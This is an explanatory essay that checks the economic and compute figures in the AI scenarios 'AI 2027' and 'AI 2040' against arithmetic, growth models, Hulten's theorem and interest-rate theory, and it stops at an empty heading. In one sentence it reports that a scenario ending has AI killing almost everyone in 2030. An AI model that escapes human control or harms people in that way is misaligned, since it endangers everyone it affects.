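# Testing narrative AI scenarios with economic growth and compute models

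## What a scenario asserts and what it means to check it

A narrative AI scenario is a story with dates about how artificial intelligence develops and how the world changes with it. It usually includes numbers, such as how much AI research speeds up once AI systems do part of it, how many AI workers a company runs, how many people still have jobs, and how fast the economy grows. Checking a scenario means asking whether those numbers could all be true together. Economists and forecasters do this with arithmetic, growth theory (the part of economics that explains why output rises over time), models that link computing power to AI ability, and records of what has happened so far.

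### Two scenarios and their numbers

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up its AI research. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. By September it has one that is better at AI research than any human, and by December one that beats the best human at every cognitive task. The story then splits into one ending where OpenBrain races on and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and another where the company slows down and people stay in control. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, meant the scenario as a loose prediction. It considered 2027 the most likely year for these advances, though its median dates were somewhat later, and thought the events of 2027 could run up to about five times slower or faster.

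The plot depends mainly on a number called the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues take to be about half of AI progress; the other half comes from more computing power. It measures speed relative to research without AI, so if the cost of training a given model would normally halve every year, a multiplier of 100 makes it halve every 3.65 days. The cost would perhaps halve only five or ten times at that pace before research runs into diminishing returns.

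The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that the group recommends but does not expect governments to carry out. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In its announcement, the group puts the arrival of superintelligence at 2030 without such action and at 2040 with it. Companies publish their AI research, and in the mid-2030s the two governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts while huge numbers of these systems work in the economy and on AI safety. Although the group does not predict that the plan will be adopted, it does predict the effects the plan would have. The growth and employment figures are among these predictions, so they can be checked whether or not governments sign a deal.

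| Quantity | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of AI research | 1.5x (early 2026), 3x (January 2027), 4x (March), 10x (June), 25x (August), 50x (September); algorithms only | 1.2x (2027) |
| AI workers | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders at 30x speed (March 2027); 300,000 copies at about 50x human speed (September 2027); one company only | Millions to billions at the level of top human experts (mid-2030s) |
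| Automation or employment | All coding at OpenBrain (March 2027); no share for the whole economy | 62% in work (2027); 8% of Americans in paid work (2036–37) |
| Output | "Stratospheric" growth (2028); a million new robots a month (end of 2028); a robot economy that could double in about a year | About 85% growth a year (2032–33); a ceiling of one doubling a year; world output up about 200-fold over the 2030s |

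The rows are less comparable than they look. The 62 percent is the share of the population with jobs. One reader of the AI Futures Project's online dashboard subtracted it from 100 percent to get the unemployment rate, which would have meant 38 percent unemployment in 2027, and the dashboard now includes a note on the definition. For 2028, *AI 2027* describes growth with an adjective and gives no rate, so testing its economy requires using what it says about robots.

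### Arithmetic

The simplest test is arithmetic, and it needs no theory of AI or economics. Growth at a rate *g* a year doubles output in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is 35 years at 2 percent, 2.6 years at 30 percent, and one year at 100 percent. *AI 2040* has world output rising 200-fold over a decade, which is between seven and eight doublings, or about 70 percent a year on average. Doubling every year would give a 1,024-fold rise, so the 200-fold figure is below the scenario's own ceiling. When the scenario came out, the footnote with this figure gave the growth as "200x orders of magnitude", which is a one followed by 200 zeros. A reader of the announcement caught the error.

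Many arithmetic checks compare stocks with flows. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the number of robots in existence; a flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the number of robots built each month. Flows have to add up to the change in the stock. *AI 2027* has factories building a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If monthly production doubles smoothly over the next year, factories add about 17 million robots in 2029. A scenario with that production and 100 million new robots at work by the end of 2029 would contradict itself, whatever one believes about AI.

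The same kind of bookkeeping applies to AI progress. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its computation and also finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result has four times the effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, forecasters count progress in doublings, which add. Suppose each factor normally supplies half of a year's doublings, and AI makes only algorithmic progress ten times faster. Total progress then runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times its normal pace, which is close enough to the "about 5x" that *AI 2027* gives for June 2027. The scenario also describes a training run of 10^28 operations as a thousand times larger than GPT-4's 2 × 10^25. The actual ratio is 500, but the difference doesn't affect the story.

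A scenario's figures sometimes appear inconsistent because they are in different units. In *AI 2040*, governments pay every citizen a dividend. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold rise, while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in two years, so the dividend's share of output would have to rise 16-fold. In 2025, $25,000 was more than a quarter of American output per person. Even if output per person had tripled by 2033, the dividend would start at nearly a tenth of it, and sixteen times that is more than the whole economy produces. The likely explanation is that the scenario pegs the dividend to computing power and adjusts its dollars for an extreme fall in other prices, both of which Alexander mentions. The dividend and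 the growth rate would then be in different units, and a reader would learn little about either by comparing them.

### Consistency under a stated theory

Working out whether a billion AI workers would make the economy double in a year requires a theory of how inputs turn into output, not just arithmetic. The answer depends heavily on how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by one percent.

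A toy economy shows why the elasticity of substitution matters. Machine work and human work contribute to output with equal weight, and the economy starts with one unit of each, so output is 1. Machine work then increases 100-fold while human work stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or 1.98, and no further amount of machine work would take it past 2. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √1)², or about 30.

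The labor share, the part of total income paid to workers, ends up differing just as sharply between the two versions. It starts at 50 percent in both. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the labor share ends at 99 percent in the economy that barely doubled and at 9 percent in the one that grew 30-fold, though workers' total pay rises in both.

Modelers have to get the elasticity from somewhere, and usually they calibrate, which means that they set a parameter so that the model reproduces chosen data. If firms have tended to raise machine work by 6 percent relative to human work whenever its relative price fell by 10 percent, an elasticity of 0.6 reproduces the record. Whether it still holds for machines that can do a person's whole job is another matter, and the old record cannot settle it. (A modeler who calibrates to the scenario's own figures has a worse problem, since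 the test then assumes what it should examine.)

So whether a growth figure passes depends on the theory used to test it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI lets capital replace labor, so that capital can in effect reproduce itself, and models in which AI also does research, so that capital improves itself. The first change typically speeds up growth and lowers the labor share, and the second speeds up growth further. The numbers in *AI 2040* have at least a chance of being right under these models, but almost no chance under the reasoning of Moll and Imas (2026). In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they hold that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already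 under way but doubt that it will quickly raise output. On their view, a scenario could be right about research speed and badly wrong about growth, which is a good reason to test the rows of the table one at a time.

### Consistency with data

A checker can test a scenario directly against data once its dates have passed, as some of those in *AI 2027* now have. For later dates, the checker has to compare the scenario with past trends or present measurements, and the choice of comparison can decide the result. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Such growth looks absurd given that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. But the growth of world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, so a further acceleration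 would not be new. Choosing between these records requires judging which part of the past the AI era will resemble.

Measurements of the present can be more useful. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which estimates how fast industry could expand with current production methods, gives a doubling time of 1.1 years if factories run as they do now, 0.82 years if every plant works around the clock as in a wartime mobilization, and 0.5 years if no machine ever stops. It places a fully autonomous robot economy between the last two. In *AI 2027*, a truly autonomous robot economy would double in about a year, a little slower than this estimate. These are maximum rates, so they show that current production methods don't rule out the scenario's growth rate, but not whether owners, regulators and customers would allow it.

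Anyone comparing the two documents should distinguish continuous from annual growth rates. The 1.1-year doubling time corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 0.61 a year, which compounds to 84 percent over twelve months. At an annual growth rate of 61 percent, doubling would take almost a year and a half.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

A scenario that passes every test is possible as far as anyone can tell, but it can still be improbable, because each added detail makes it less likely. If a story makes five claims, each 80 percent likely given that the earlier ones came true, the whole story has a 33 percent chance, and both scenarios make far more than five claims. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, since most of the team expected slower progress. Plan A's authors give odds of 5 to 20 percent that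 anything like it will happen. Neither estimate is evidence that the scenarios are incoherent, and greater coherence would not raise either estimate by much.

A failed test is just as easy to misread, because a test under a theory checks the story, the theory and the calibration data together. Failure means that at least one of them is wrong, without showing which. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics experiments more than a century ago, and it applies with more force in economics, where theories have weaker support. An economist in 1750 with a sound model of the previous thousand years would have rejected any story in which income per person doubled every 35 years or so for a century and a half, and the model would have been wrong. Arithmetic is the exception. If a story's robot numbers still don't add up once the units are right, the story has to change.

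How much a failure should count therefore depends on how well the theory has done elsewhere and on whether its evidence covers the conditions the scenario describes. Moll and Imas can appeal to a long record of large inventions that raised growth slowly. A defender of *AI 2040* can reply that none of those inventions could do the work of a top expert. This disagreement is about whether evidence from past inventions applies to AI that can, and a more precise calculation would not resolve it.

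### Stories first, models second

Environmental researchers met the same problem decades earlier and developed a procedure for it. Joseph Alcamo, a modeler of global environmental change, named it "story and simulation" in a 2001 report for the European Environment Agency. A panel of experts and interested parties first writes storylines. A smaller team then assigns numbers to the driving forces, such as population and income, and modelers compute what follows for water, land or emissions. The panel reviews the results and revises any storyline that the models cannot reproduce, and the cycle repeats until the storylines and numbers agree. Alcamo cautioned that another panel might write quite different storylines from the same starting point, and that assigning the numbers relies heavily on the team's judgment.

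The best-known product of this tradition is the set of Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which climate researchers use to study emissions and the cost of cutting them. It began with five narratives, including a turn to sustainability, a world of rival regions and a boom powered by fossil fuels. Demographers and economists projected population, education, urbanization and economic output for each narrative, and six teams then ran their own models of energy and land use on these projections. Because several teams modeled the same narrative, readers can see how much of a result comes from the narrative and how much from the choice of model.

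The pathways come without probabilities, but users have treated one coherent, widely available scenario as a forecast. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that many studies treated the highest-emission scenario as business as usual, although its designers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future.

Some work on AI now follows the same order. RAND, an American research organization, describes a "Tool World" of narrow AI systems and an "Agent World" of more general ones, runs a growth model many times on both, and warns readers not to take the results as predictions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) turns three paths of AI capability (modest, substantial and extreme) into paths for output, the labor share, wages and unemployment up to 2030. The research group Epoch AI starts with the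 model instead. Its *GATE* (2025) has no fixed story, and users choose the assumptions and see what kind of AI transition results.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. During this work, it ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people. It supported the main dates with its own forecasting models, and the growth figures in *AI 2040* also come from its own economic model. A team that writes both the scenario and the model can keep them closely consistent, but that agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a model built by people who had no stake in the scenario.

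## Arithmetic checks on growth, revenue and numbers of AI workers

An outsider can test many of a scenario's numbers without its team's model by using identities, which are statements that are true by definition, such as that revenue equals price times quantity. An identity can show what else has to happen for a number to come true, but not whether it will.

### Growth

The 200-fold rise in world output that the AI Futures Project gives for the 2030s is only just consistent with the scenario's 85 percent growth in 2032–33 and its ceiling of one doubling a year. Two years at 85 percent multiply output by 3.4, which leaves a 58-fold rise for the other eight years. If growth is 3 percent in 2030 and 2031, it has to average 95 percent from 2034 to 2039. If it is already 20 percent in 2030 and 2031, it has to average 85 percent. Both averages are under the ceiling, but one year of zero growth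 after 2033 would hold the total to about 160-fold at best, even if output doubled in each of the other five years.

The AI Futures Project adds that the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold, because population barely grows and governments pay out a dividend. World output per person was about $14,000 in 2025, so a 200-fold rise would bring it to nearly $3 million a year. But wealth is a stock rather than an annual flow, so it would rise by the same factor as output only if the ratio of wealth to annual output stayed constant. That ratio would probably fall in an economy where machines pay for themselves in a year or so.

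Measured growth also depends on which year's prices the model uses to add up output. Suppose that computing and robots take 10 percent of spending, and that over a decade their quantity rises 2,000-fold while the quantity of everything else doubles. At the starting year's prices, output rises by 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 2, or about 202-fold. If computing and robots become so cheap that they still take only 10 percent of spending at the end, output rises just 2.2-fold at the final year's prices. Statistical offices usually update the prices every year, which would give about fourfold growth in this example.

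Conventional forecasts are far from *AI 2040* on all of these measures. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics projects world growth averaging 2.4 percent a year in the 2030s, or close to 3 percent with an AI breakthrough, which compounds to 27 or 34 percent over ten years. According to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*, the World Bank projects potential growth of about 2.2 percent a year for this decade, and its optimistic AI scenarios put growth in the 2030s above the average of the 2000s. Even the 5 percent a year that Moll and Imas treat as the top of a reasonable baseline for advanced economies compounds to only 63 percent in a decade. Faster adoption of the same technology could not close a gap this wide, so the forecasters must disagree about what AI will be able to do or how an economy responds to it.

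Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the scenario's economic argument weak even if one accepts its technological assumptions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less critical in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calling the team overly optimistic but not crazy. He thinks the plan would hold up even if the economic effects were much smaller.

### Revenue

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mainly forecasts when AI will automate coding, but the post presenting it also includes a very simple revenue forecast. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. If the trend continues, it reaches $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. The arithmetic is correct, since this is a 5,000-fold increase, which takes ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 6.04 years at that growth rate.

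World output was about $117 trillion in 2025. If it grows 5 percent a year, including inflation, the comparison looks like this:

| End of year | AI revenue on the 4.1-fold trend | World output | Revenue relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $82 billion | $123 trillion | 0.07% |
| 2027 | $336 billion | $129 trillion | 0.3% |
| 2028 | $1.4 trillion | $135 trillion | 1% |
| 2029 | $5.7 trillion | $142 trillion | 4% |
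| 2030 | $23 trillion | $149 trillion | 16% |
| 2031 | $95 trillion | $157 trillion | 61% |

Revenue includes what a business passes on to its suppliers, while output counts only the value that each business adds, so the last column isn't strictly a share, and total business sales in a modern economy exceed its output. Still, the increase in the final row is very large, with AI companies gaining $72 trillion in sales in 2031 alone. Wages make up a little over half of world output, so this is close to the total wages of all the world's workers that year. If buyers cut no other spending and all the new revenue counted as output, the world economy would grow by 48 percent that year. The revenue trend and ordinary growth can therefore both continue until about 2029. After that, either AI companies take over a huge part of what people now earn, or output grows at something like the rates in *AI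 2040*, or AI revenue grows more slowly than the trend.

The AI Futures Project concedes that the method is a bit silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off, but gives the trend some weight because AI could in principle do everything. Revenue would reach $100 trillion in late 2033 if it tripled every year from the start, but not until 2038 if it doubled every year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that the leading company's revenue would grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, with the yearly growth factor falling from 3.5 to 3.1.

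So far growth has sped up instead. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated that if the leading developers keep up their recent fivefold annual growth, their annualized revenue will be about $1 trillion at the end of 2027. That is three times the figure in the table, and at the same pace revenue would reach $100 trillion in late 2030. But faster early growth only brings forward the year in which developers would need to find a source for that much revenue.

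Revenue forecasts can also be checked against growth in computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found from chip sales that world AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate holds while revenue grows 4.1-fold a year, each unit of computing would have to earn 15 times as much after six years. Li's other measure, the capacity to run AI agents, grew 4.6-fold because newer chips do this work better. If that rate holds instead, revenue per unit of agent capacity could halve by 2031 and total revenue would still grow 4.1-fold a year.

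Growth in computing capacity can also be checked against the spending it would require. In May 2026 Epoch AI put AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Dean assumes that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, so spending would have to grow almost 1.9-fold a year for capacity to keep growing 2.6-fold. At that rate, spending would reach about $22 trillion a year by 2031, or a seventh of the world output in the table.

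Prices are harder to estimate. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, they would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. But according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47 percent a quarter. After five quarters at that rate, the same sales would bring in between $110 billion and $220 billion a year. Actual revenue should be well above this, because customers tend to move to better and more expensive models as old ones get cheap. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. That should hold prices up for now, but it is little evidence about prices in 2031.

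### AI workers

The computing power a company has for running AI workers limits how many copies it can run and how fast. The number of copies times the speed of each, as a multiple of normal speed, can't exceed that computing power divided by what one copy needs at normal speed. A company can run fewer copies at a higher speed, but a scenario that raises both must also include more chips or a more efficient model.

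Dean takes human thinking speed to be about ten words a second and gives the speed of AI copies in tokens. A token is usually about three quarters of a word, but some people treat the two as equal, so his figures convert to a range. Multiplying copies by speed gives the number of AI workers at human speed that the same computing could run:

| Period in 2027 | Source | Copies | Speed of each | Equivalent at human speed |
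|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Dean | 300,000 | 230 tokens a second | 5–7 million |
| March | *AI 2027* | 200,000 | 30x human | 6 million |
| Third quarter | Dean | 500,000 | 360 tokens a second | 14–18 million |
| September | *AI 2027* | 300,000 | 50x human | 15 million |
| Fourth quarter | Dean, quarterly table | 600,000 | 430 tokens a second | 19–26 million |
| End of year | Dean, summary | 1 million | 50x human | 50 million |

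*AI 2027* and its supplement give different numbers of copies, but they agree closely once speed is included, assuming that all 200,000 copies in March run at 30 times human speed. The exception is Dean's summary, which gives at least twice as much AI labor at the end of the year as his table gives for the last quarter. A late jump in efficiency could explain part of the difference.

Dean's hardware figures can also reproduce the first row. He gives the company about 4,000 specialized chips for research automation in early 2027, each reading 720 terabytes a second from memory. The model takes up 5 terabytes, and each copy's working memory adds about 0.025 terabytes. Suppose the company splits one model across four chips and has it serve 300 copies at once. To write one token for every copy, the four chips read 5 + 300 × 0.025, or 12.5 terabytes, and together they can read 2,880 terabytes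 a second. That gives about 230 tokens a second per copy. The 4,000 chips form 1,000 such groups, which run 300,000 copies in total.

Running copies faster lowers their total output, though. At one extreme, Dean has 1,000 chips running 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or about 20 million tokens a second in total. At the other, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, or 1.35 million in total. Making each copy 30 times faster cuts total output by more than nine tenths, so the largest number of copies from one calculation can't be combined with the highest speed from another.

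These checks show that *AI 2027* agrees with a supplement from the same project. Epoch AI's later work provides a more independent test. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips could be made from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. Epoch AI's summary of the full report gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Each agent works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so Li and Bye equate the agents' working hours to those of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a more efficient model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

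In *AI 2027*, the leading company has 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2027 and uses 6 percent of its share, or about 1 percent of the world total, to run AI researchers. One percent of Epoch's agents is between 330,000 and 1.7 million, a range that includes Dean's 600,000 copies. But his copies are much faster than ordinary sessions. If a typical session produces 50 tokens a second, his copies in the last quarter of 2027 are equivalent to about 5 million sessions, which is 3 to 16 times as many as 1 percent of the world's AI computing could run with frontier models. With the DeepSeek model, it could run 19 million, which is more than enough.

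So the chips could support the workforce in *AI 2027*, provided that a superhuman researcher needs less computing to run than a 2026 frontier model. Dean assumes it will, with the typical model shrinking from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Counting chips can't test that assumption, or the similar one in *AI 2040*, where billions of AI workers at the level of top experts are plausible only if each needs about as little computing as today's efficient models.

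The computing assumed per worker can easily affect these estimates more than any other input. When Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy, it also ran the calculation with each worker needing as much computation as a human brain, at 10^15 operations a second. This gave about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer than the main estimate. Even a correct count would measure hours of work rather than research progress. In July 2026 Phil Trammell argued in a report for Epoch AI that millions of automated researchers may make slower progress than one would expect from their numbers, because somebody has to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

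### Hulten's theorem

Cheaper AI labor raises total output. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, implies that the gain is roughly the share of spending on the affected tasks times the cost saving on them. For example, if a task takes 5 percent of all spending and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, this frees workers and equipment worth 0.5 percent of output. If markets had already put resources where they were most valuable, the freed workers and equipment will be worth about as much in their next use, so output rises by about 0.5 percent.

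*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) applies this rule to AI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarizes the calculation. AI could affect 20 percent of American work tasks, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Multiplying that by the average labor cost saving of 27 percent gives 1.24 percent. Acemoglu's estimate is lower, at no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, because labor is only part of what a task costs. The two figures imply that labor makes up about 57 percent of that cost. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

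The rule's result depends heavily on its inputs. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, whose 2023 estimate Cunningham also summarizes, assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy. This gives a gain of 18 percent, about 25 times Acemoglu's. Most of the difference comes from the share of work affected, which is 13 times larger, while cost savings account for only a factor of two. Acemoglu's 23 percent is probably the weakest input in either estimate. It comes from a study of computer vision, and whether automating a task is profitable depends on the cost of AI, which has been falling about 13-fold a year by Epoch AI's measure.

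Even with better inputs, the rule would be inaccurate for very large changes, because it uses only a task's initial share of spending, and that share changes as the task gets cheaper. The table shows the exact gain in output when a task that starts with 5 percent of spending becomes more productive and workers can move freely between tasks, for three elasticities of substitution between that task and the others.

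| Productivity of the task | Hulten's rule | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10 percent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Doubles | 2.5% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Rises 100-fold | 5% | 10% | 26% | 495% |

An economist can estimate the gain from a 10 percent improvement without knowing the elasticity, but the gain from a 100-fold improvement depends almost entirely on it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the other tasks would permanently limit that gain to less than 11 percent.

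One way around this is to apply the rule over short periods and update the spending shares each time. Growth of 70 percent a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.53. If all of that growth came from cheaper tasks that made up half of spending, their cost would have to fall by about 65 percent every year. If the tasks made up only Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, their cost would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 every year.

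Besides cheaper tasks, *AI 2040* depends on industry building enormous numbers of robots and AI workers. Hulten's theorem doesn't cover this expansion, because it applies only to the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. It also leaves out any speed-up in research and entirely new products, which have no share of spending to start with. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek add research separately, as one more percentage point of growth a year, and output then nearly doubles in 20 years. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a reasonable test of claims that office software will transform the economy within a decade, but a much weaker test of a story about self-reproducing industry.

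### Interest rates

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so it takes a higher return to persuade them. Faster expected growth should therefore raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation.

Take someone who can consume a little less this year in return for 1 + *r* times as much next year. If she is saving the right amount, she values the two equally. Let the value of a little extra consumption be *c*^−*θ* when she already consumes *c*, so that *θ* measures how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. Being impatient, she also divides anything she gets next year by 1 + *ρ*. If her consumption grows at rate *g*, equal value requires

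1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)^*θ*

For low rates this is close to *r* = *ρ* + *θg*, where *ρ* is impatience, *θ* is aversion and *g* is growth. With impatience of 1 percent and *θ* = 1, the exact formula gives a real interest rate of 4 percent when growth is 3 percent, and 31 percent when growth is 30 percent. With *θ* = 2, the rates are 7 and 71 percent.

If investors expected growth this fast, long-term real interest rates should be high. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), which relies on the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They found that real rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. A high risk of extinction should also raise rates, they argued, because nobody gains from savings after the world ends. Long-term real rates were low at the time,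 so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, within about 30 years. Yields on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds had risen to about 2.5 percent by 2025, but government borrowing and central bank policy can explain a rise of that size without AI.

Low bond yields are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but they do little to rule out that investors give it a one-in-ten chance. Suppose that *θ* = 1 and growth will either stay at 3 percent for 30 years or jump to 30 percent after ten years. Investors would want 4 percent a year on a 30-year bond if they were certain of ordinary growth and 21 percent if they were certain of the jump. If they gave the jump a 10 percent chance, they would want only 4.4 percent, and a 50 percent chance would raise the rate to just 6.4 percent. Investors value a bond's payout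 most in futures where they are poor, so the chance of a boom has little effect on what they will pay for the bond.

Critics have also questioned whether the formula applies to the people who buy bonds. The formula concerns their own consumption, and an investor who expects to lose her job to AI while others collect the gains has a strong reason to save more, which pushes rates down. It is also hard for someone who disagrees with the market to correct it. She could bet on higher rates, but if other investors change their minds only shortly before the boom, she will have waited years for money she no longer needs.

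The formula can also test a scenario without relying on what investors now believe. If consumption in *AI 2040* grows as fast as output, at 85 percent a year, the real interest rate has to be about 87 percent with *θ* = 1 and about 246 percent with *θ* = 2. A robot factory that reproduces itself once a year earns its owner about 100 percent a year, which is enough for *θ* = 1 but not for *θ* = 2. With *θ* = 2 and a return of 100 percent, people would choose consumption growth of only about 41 percent a year. They would want to spend more of their future wealth early, which would leave less to invest in robots unless governments or companies saved for them.

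## Growth theory: how much output a given share of automation allows

Hulten's theorem is inaccurate for large changes, so economists who study automation often use a task model instead. This model treats production as a long list of tasks, each done by people or machines. If a scenario gives both an automation share and a growth rate, readers can use the model to check whether that much automation could produce that much growth.

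### The task model

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a version in which firms can do each task with labor or capital (machines, buildings and software). Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. A task is automated when firms switch from people to machines.

Total output combines the tasks:

*Y* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

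Here *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, *a*ᵢ is its importance, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task's term shrinks toward zero as the task becomes abundant and grows as it becomes scarce. Every task is then essential, and a scarce one limits total output however abundant the others become. Economists call such tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a brittle rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else on board worked. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

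Suppose now that machines make some tasks free and unlimited, and that these tasks take a share *s* of all spending at the start. The amount done of every other task stays the same. In a competitive economy, a task's share of spending equals its term's share of the sum in the formula. The terms of the free tasks vanish, so the sum falls to 1 − *s* of its old size, and output changes by the factor

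(1 − *s*)^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*))

With *σ* = 0.5, this is 1/(1 − *s*). If machines did for free the tasks that account for half of spending, output would only double. Ten years of 30 percent annual growth raises output about 14-fold, which would require machines to do for free the tasks that account for 93 percent of spending.

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinite free software would raise output by 2 percent at *σ* = 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They take cognitive work to be half of labor's two-thirds share, or a third of the economy. Doing all of it for free would raise output by 19 percent at *σ* = 0.3.

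Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the same 19 percent for an AI that replaces half of all economic inputs. The formula gives 35 percent for that case, so "half" probably means half of labor income.

### Freed workers and additional machines

The formula assumes that the people and machines who used to do the free tasks then sit idle. If they move to the remaining tasks and are just as useful there, the amount done of each remaining task, and therefore output, is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*), which brings the total gain to (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−*σ*)). Free tasks are also an extreme case, so the last column below is for tasks that become 100 times cheaper instead. In each row, the affected tasks initially account for half of all spending.

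| Elasticity *σ* | Free, other tasks unchanged | Free, workers and machines move | 100 times cheaper, workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold | 10-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold | 1,024-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | 10-fold |
| 2 | No limit | No limit | 50-fold |

At low elasticities, output is almost the same whether a task becomes 100 times cheaper or free, because the other tasks already limit output. Near 1 the difference is enormous, and the 512-fold gain comes mostly from assuming that tasks become free, so it is a poor guide to any likely economy. At 1 and above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another, so there are no weak links and any free task makes output infinite.

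Explosive growth also requires less automation if workers and machines can move to other tasks. With *σ* = 0.5, the 14-fold rise requires free tasks worth 73 percent of spending with movement, compared with 93 percent without it. The real threshold would fall somewhere in between, since a laid-off programmer is not immediately as good at nursing as a nurse.

A growing economy can build more machines too. They help with every task that machines do, old or new, but not with the tasks that people still do. The most that any amount of investment could achieve is therefore to make all the machine tasks free. Call labor's share of spending at the start *L*, and call *l* the part of it that went to the tasks people still do at the end. If every worker moves to those tasks, the labor in them rises by the factor *L*/*l*, and the ceiling on output is

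*L* × *l*^(−1/(1−*σ*))

If machines take over half of what people do, with *L* at two thirds and *l* at one third, the ceiling is 6 times the old output at *σ* = 0.5 and 3.2 times at *σ* = 0.3. These ceilings are far above the 1.5-fold and 1.19-fold gains with everything else unchanged, so anyone who dismisses a growth figure using the simple formula has probably done so too quickly. Output still has a ceiling, though, and only more automation or people getting better at their remaining work can raise it.

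### Evidence on the elasticity

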